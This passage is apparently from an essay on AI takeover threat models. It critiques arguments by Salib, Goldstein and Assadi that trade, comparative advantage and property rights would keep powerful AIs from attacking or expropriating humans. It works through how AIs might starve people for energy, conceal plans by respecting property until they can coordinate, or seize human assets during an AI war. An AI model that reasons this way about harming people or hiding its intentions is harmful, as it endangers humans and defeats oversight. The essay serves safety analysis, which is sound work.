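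Their appendix works through a three-round version with smaller numbers. Each completed trade adds 4 to both totals, a side that attacks alone gets 10, and each side gets 2 if both attack. Three trades bring 12, more than the 10 from attacking alone, so trading throughout is an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein also call it the only risk-dominant one, which roughly means that trading is the better choice for a player with no idea what the other will do. But on these numbers the two choices tie, because each brings 6 on average against an opponent equally likely to attack or trade. A fourth round would make trading the better choice.

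A more important assumption is that an attacker ends up with the same total whichever round it attacks in, so it loses everything it gained from earlier trades. If it kept those gains, it would do best to trade twice and attack in the third round, for a total of 4 + 4 + 10 = 18. Both sides would then attack in the first round if they reasoned back from the last, as Gemini did in Chupilkin's experiment.

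Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no known end. But if attackers keep their earlier gains, each side must always expect about 1,667 more trades, so a total of 1,667 is not enough.

They also leave out discounting, saying it would only increase the number of trades needed. But discounting can mean that no number of trades of the same size is enough. If an AI values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, all future trades together are worth at most 3000 to it, however long trade lasts. Peace then requires trades that are larger or that grow over time.

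As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein cite a survey that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also mention that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In these cases, however, both sides were human and neither could do all of the other's work, so they are weak evidence about a partner that could replace the people it trades with.

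### Comparative advantage

In *44*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested to Salib that AIs far more powerful than people would simply take what people own. Salib answered with the example of Alice, the world's best tax lawyer, who earns $2,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $1,000 in fees. Betty, a tax preparer, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice therefore gains $700 by hiring Betty, even though Alice is better at the job.

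Betty has a *comparative advantage* in preparing taxes because she gives up less than Alice does by spending time on them. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at every task might still hire them for some, so that it can concentrate on what it values most. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Any chips it uses to guide a cleaning robot can't be used to find primes, so it might pay people to look after its servers.

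An AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time the way Alice is. It is more likely to be short of chips or energy, and these two shortages have very different consequences for people. Suppose a maintenance job takes a robot two hours of chip time and 3 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A person can do it without any chips, but needs 20 kilowatt-hours of energy for food, heating and other needs.

| | Chip-hour worth $10, kilowatt-hour worth $0.05 | Chip-hour worth $0.10, kilowatt-hour worth $1 |
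|---|---|---|
| Robot | $20.15 | $3.20 |
| Person | $1 | $20 |

When chips are scarce, the AI saves $19.15 by hiring the person. When energy is scarce, the robot is cheaper, and the AI also has a reason to take the person's energy supply. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI might seize the world's power production and let people starve. They reply that a more capable AI might build fusion reactors, which would leave it short of chips instead.

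### When trade with humans stops paying

Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an AI can do a day's human work with 1 kilowatt-hour, it won't pay more than that, even if the worker needs 20 to survive. Filan raised this objection, and Salib agreed that if far more people could do the available jobs than AIs needed, wages could fall almost to zero and people would die. Salib also pointed to economic models in which human wages stay high for a long time. The outcome depends on how many useful tasks remain and how many people can do them.

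Dealing with people might also take more effort than their work is worth. Filan gave the example of server racks so delicate that explaining to a cleaner which parts to touch, and with which broom, takes longer than doing the job. Salib conceded that this can prevent trade. The article partly answers the problem by saying that AIs would have a reason to develop technologies such as brain-computer interfaces if these made people more useful to them.

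Even profitable trade may not protect people if taking their resources is more profitable. Suppose a person's work brings an AI $700 a year after wages, but the AI could earn $1,000 a year from the land and energy she uses. The AI does better by trading with her than by leaving her alone, but it does best by replacing her. As the AI improves, her work may become more valuable to it because it frees better chips for other tasks, but her land may become more valuable too. Comparative advantage doesn't determine which value grows faster.

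Filan still objected that trade may have a foreseeable end. If both sides know that AIs will have no use for people in ten years, they can expect a war then. Each side then has a reason to strike a little earlier than the other, which brings the danger back to the present. Salib accepted this argument for an end that is near and predictable. He replied that the end might be distant or uncertain, and that people and AIs could use the intervening years to make a better future more likely. For example, an AI might accept limits on AI progress as a condition of having rights.

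This unravelling happens only if both sides can gain by striking first. The AIs in premise 1 are far stronger than humanity and may have nothing to fear from a human attack. Such an AI could keep trading until the last profitable day and then attack. People would gain years of peace and perhaps great wealth, but they would have no protection once the trade ended.

### Property without work

In *48*, a later episode of the podcast, Filan interviewed Assadi, who wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages and own property. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi does not assume that AIs would want human labour. Assadi argues that people could live on income from land and shares while AIs did all the work, and that AIs would not take people's property because doing so would make every other owner less secure.

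He compares humans to the people of Alaska, whose property he values at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and divide that property among themselves. He thinks they don't partly because people in every other state would then wonder whether they might be next. Owners who expect to lose their property also have little reason to work or invest.

Assadi's main historical example is war communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories after 1917. He says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures can't show how much damage the confiscations did. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the economy needed, whereas the people in Assadi's scenario do no work.

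Filan made a similar objection. Alaskans are much like other Americans, but AIs could distinguish productive owners from unproductive ones and take property only from the unproductive. Assadi replied that today's productive AIs would expect better models to replace them one day. They would then be in the same position as humans, living on what they had saved, so they would not want a rule that lets others rob the unproductive.

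The more humans own, the stronger this fear must be to deter an AI from taking their property. Suppose humans own 1% of all property, and an AI that owns 10% would get a tenth of whatever they lost. The AI would gain 0.1% of the total, so it should refuse if the precedent raised its own risk of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. If humans owned 50%, the AI would gain 5%, and only an added risk above 33 percentage points would deter it. Assadi's argument therefore works best when humans own very little, although a tiny share of a vast AI economy might still be a lot by today's standards.

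AIs that expected to stay useful forever would not have this fear. Filan suggested that developers might upgrade old AIs, whose design and training they can record, much more easily than they could upgrade people. Assadi answered that people might be upgradable too. He added that even the most secure AIs would depend on weaker ones, which might go on strike or demand higher wages if they felt threatened. For example, if the strongest AIs paid weaker AIs 40 a year in wages and seized human property worth 5, a 5% wage increase demanded in response would cost them 2 a year and wipe out their gain within three years.

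Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. A human conqueror can't turn a defeated population into copies of himself, so conquest may be more tempting for AIs. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs might wreck their own computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple work.

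The proposal also has an internal difficulty. If AIs own themselves, people can no longer own them, and Assadi compares this change to the end of slavery. But abolition removed a whole class of property and left houses, farms and companies in private hands. Owners can evidently accept one large exception to property rights without fearing for the rest of their property, and AIs might treat human property as another exception.

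### The Tasmanians

British settlers arrived in Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. As sheep farms spread across Aboriginal hunting grounds in the 1820s, war broke out, and Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists. The governor declared martial law in 1828, and in 1830 he sent over 2,000 soldiers and civilians across the island to drive the remaining Aboriginal people from the settled districts. By 1835 the colonial government had moved nearly all of the roughly 200 survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Their descendants still live in Tasmania.

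Trade did not protect the Aboriginal people. The settlers had convicts to do their work, and they wanted to graze sheep on the grassland that Aboriginal people needed for hunting kangaroos. The convicts correspond to the robots in the earlier example, and the grassland to the energy that was in short supply.

The settlers' system of property rights did not protect Aboriginal people either. The colonial government granted land to settlers and enforced their claims against each other while refusing to recognise Aboriginal ownership. Settlers had no reason to fear that their own land would be taken next, because everyone knew who was a British subject with a land grant and who was not. Taking Aboriginal land did not make the economy collapse, and wool exports grew.

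The case is not a fair test of Assadi's proposal, which depends on AIs and humans sharing one property system. Aboriginal Tasmanians had never been part of the settlers' system. British banks had not lent them money, and settlers owned no shares in Aboriginal companies. If humans owed AIs money, and AIs owned shares in human companies and settled their own disputes in the same courts as humans, taking human property would harm the AIs more than taking Aboriginal property harmed the settlers.

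But sharing a property system doesn't always protect people either. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants of Jewish descent. Creditors could not collect loans from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The harm spread through the economy much as Assadi would predict, but the confiscations continued because the Inquisition kept the money while others bore most of the losses.

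### A jump in coordination

Assadi's argument also assumes that AIs can't easily agree to rob only humans. They need property rules partly because they don't trust each other. If they became able to read and verify each other's code, they could bind themselves to a rule that protected every AI's property, including the savings of outdated models, but no human's. No AI would then have to fear being robbed next. AIs that could merge, as Dai imagines, would not need that rule.

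Such a sudden jump would be especially dangerous, because people might learn of it only when the AIs acted on it. An AI that expected the jump would have little reason to rob people beforehand, since it could take the same property later without frightening other AIs. People therefore could not infer its later plans from its respect for their property in the meantime. People who saw the jump coming might want to act first, as in the bargaining models of shifting power.

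If coordination improved gradually, as Barnett expects, some AIs could verify each other before others could. The AIs left out would share the humans' interest in keeping the old rules. They could refuse to trade with the new group, but this would help only while the group still needed them.

### Trade and property during a war between AIs

Neither argument was designed for a war between AI coalitions, which changes the incentives in both. War shortens the time a coalition has to benefit from trade. Suppose a coalition could gain 5 units of strength by stripping human-owned factories, or buy 1 unit a month from them for as long as they ran. It would gain more by buying if peace lasted for years. But in a war that will end in three months, buying would bring only 3 units, so the coalition has a reason to seize the factories immediately.

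War can also make human labour more valuable. If the fighting destroys chips, each job that people can do instead frees some of the remaining chips for weapons and planning. But if it destroys power stations, the energy that keeps people alive becomes scarcer. A coalition's choice of targets may therefore affect whether its enemy still wants human workers.

Human workers who are useful to one coalition are a target for the other. In Thompson's model, rivals compete for workers by treating them better, but an AI at war might instead bomb the factories where they work for its rival. Luring the workers away would be better for them and would strengthen the AI, but bombing may be quicker.

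Property rules are also vulnerable, because an AI coalition could take the property of people on the enemy's side without alarming its own members. In 1918, for example, the United States government auctioned the American branch of the German company Bayer, which it had seized as enemy property. American owners had little reason to fear being next, because the war made it clear who counted as an enemy.

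Humans allied with an AI coalition might be safer during a war than in peacetime, because coalition members who feel threatened can defect. Suppose coalition A consists of an AI with strength 45 and a weaker one with strength 10, coalition B has strength 50, and humans have none. A leads 55 to 50. If the stronger AI in A robs its human allies, the weaker one may conclude that it will be next and join B, which would then lead 60 to 45. The stronger AI therefore has a reason to respect human property while the war lasts, even though humans add no strength to either side.

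This protection weakens once B is defeated, because the weaker AI can no longer defect. If it foresees this, it may demand guarantees while it still can. Those guarantees would cover humans if they protected all weak owners, but not if they were promised only to the weaker AI. If the two AIs can make a binding agreement that protects only the weaker one, as premise 3 assumes, robbing humans need not alarm it.

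### Being worth keeping and having a say

If either argument is right about the winners of a war, premise 4 is false and people keep something in the settlement, but they may still be unable to affect who wins or what the AIs do. Salib gave the example of Guatemala, whose resources the United States could seize with little military difficulty. It buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because trade is cheaper than conquest. But in 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, which had taken land from an American fruit company. Guatemala remained a trading partner throughout, but trade did not give its voters control over who governed them.

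Salib and Goldstein make a related point about AIs. They note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote, and that governments rarely tax these groups so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of trade. In a world run by AIs, people might be in the same position. Their property would be safe as long as the AIs gained by protecting it, and people would have no vote if that changed.

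An AI that needs human labour might force people to work rather than pay them, as armies and empires have often done. Workers have bargaining power only if they can refuse to work and their refusal would harm the AI. If electricity workers could stop a coalition's data centres by going on strike, they could bargain over the terms of their work and perhaps over the war itself. They would lose that power if the AI could replace them within a day, even if it still employed them because they were cheap.

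The people in Assadi's scenario have even less influence through work, since they do none. AIs respect their property because of how other AIs would react, whatever the owners do. The owners could gain influence if they were free to choose which coalition could rent their data centres. But a coalition that would lose the war because of that choice would have a very strong reason to seize the data centres first.
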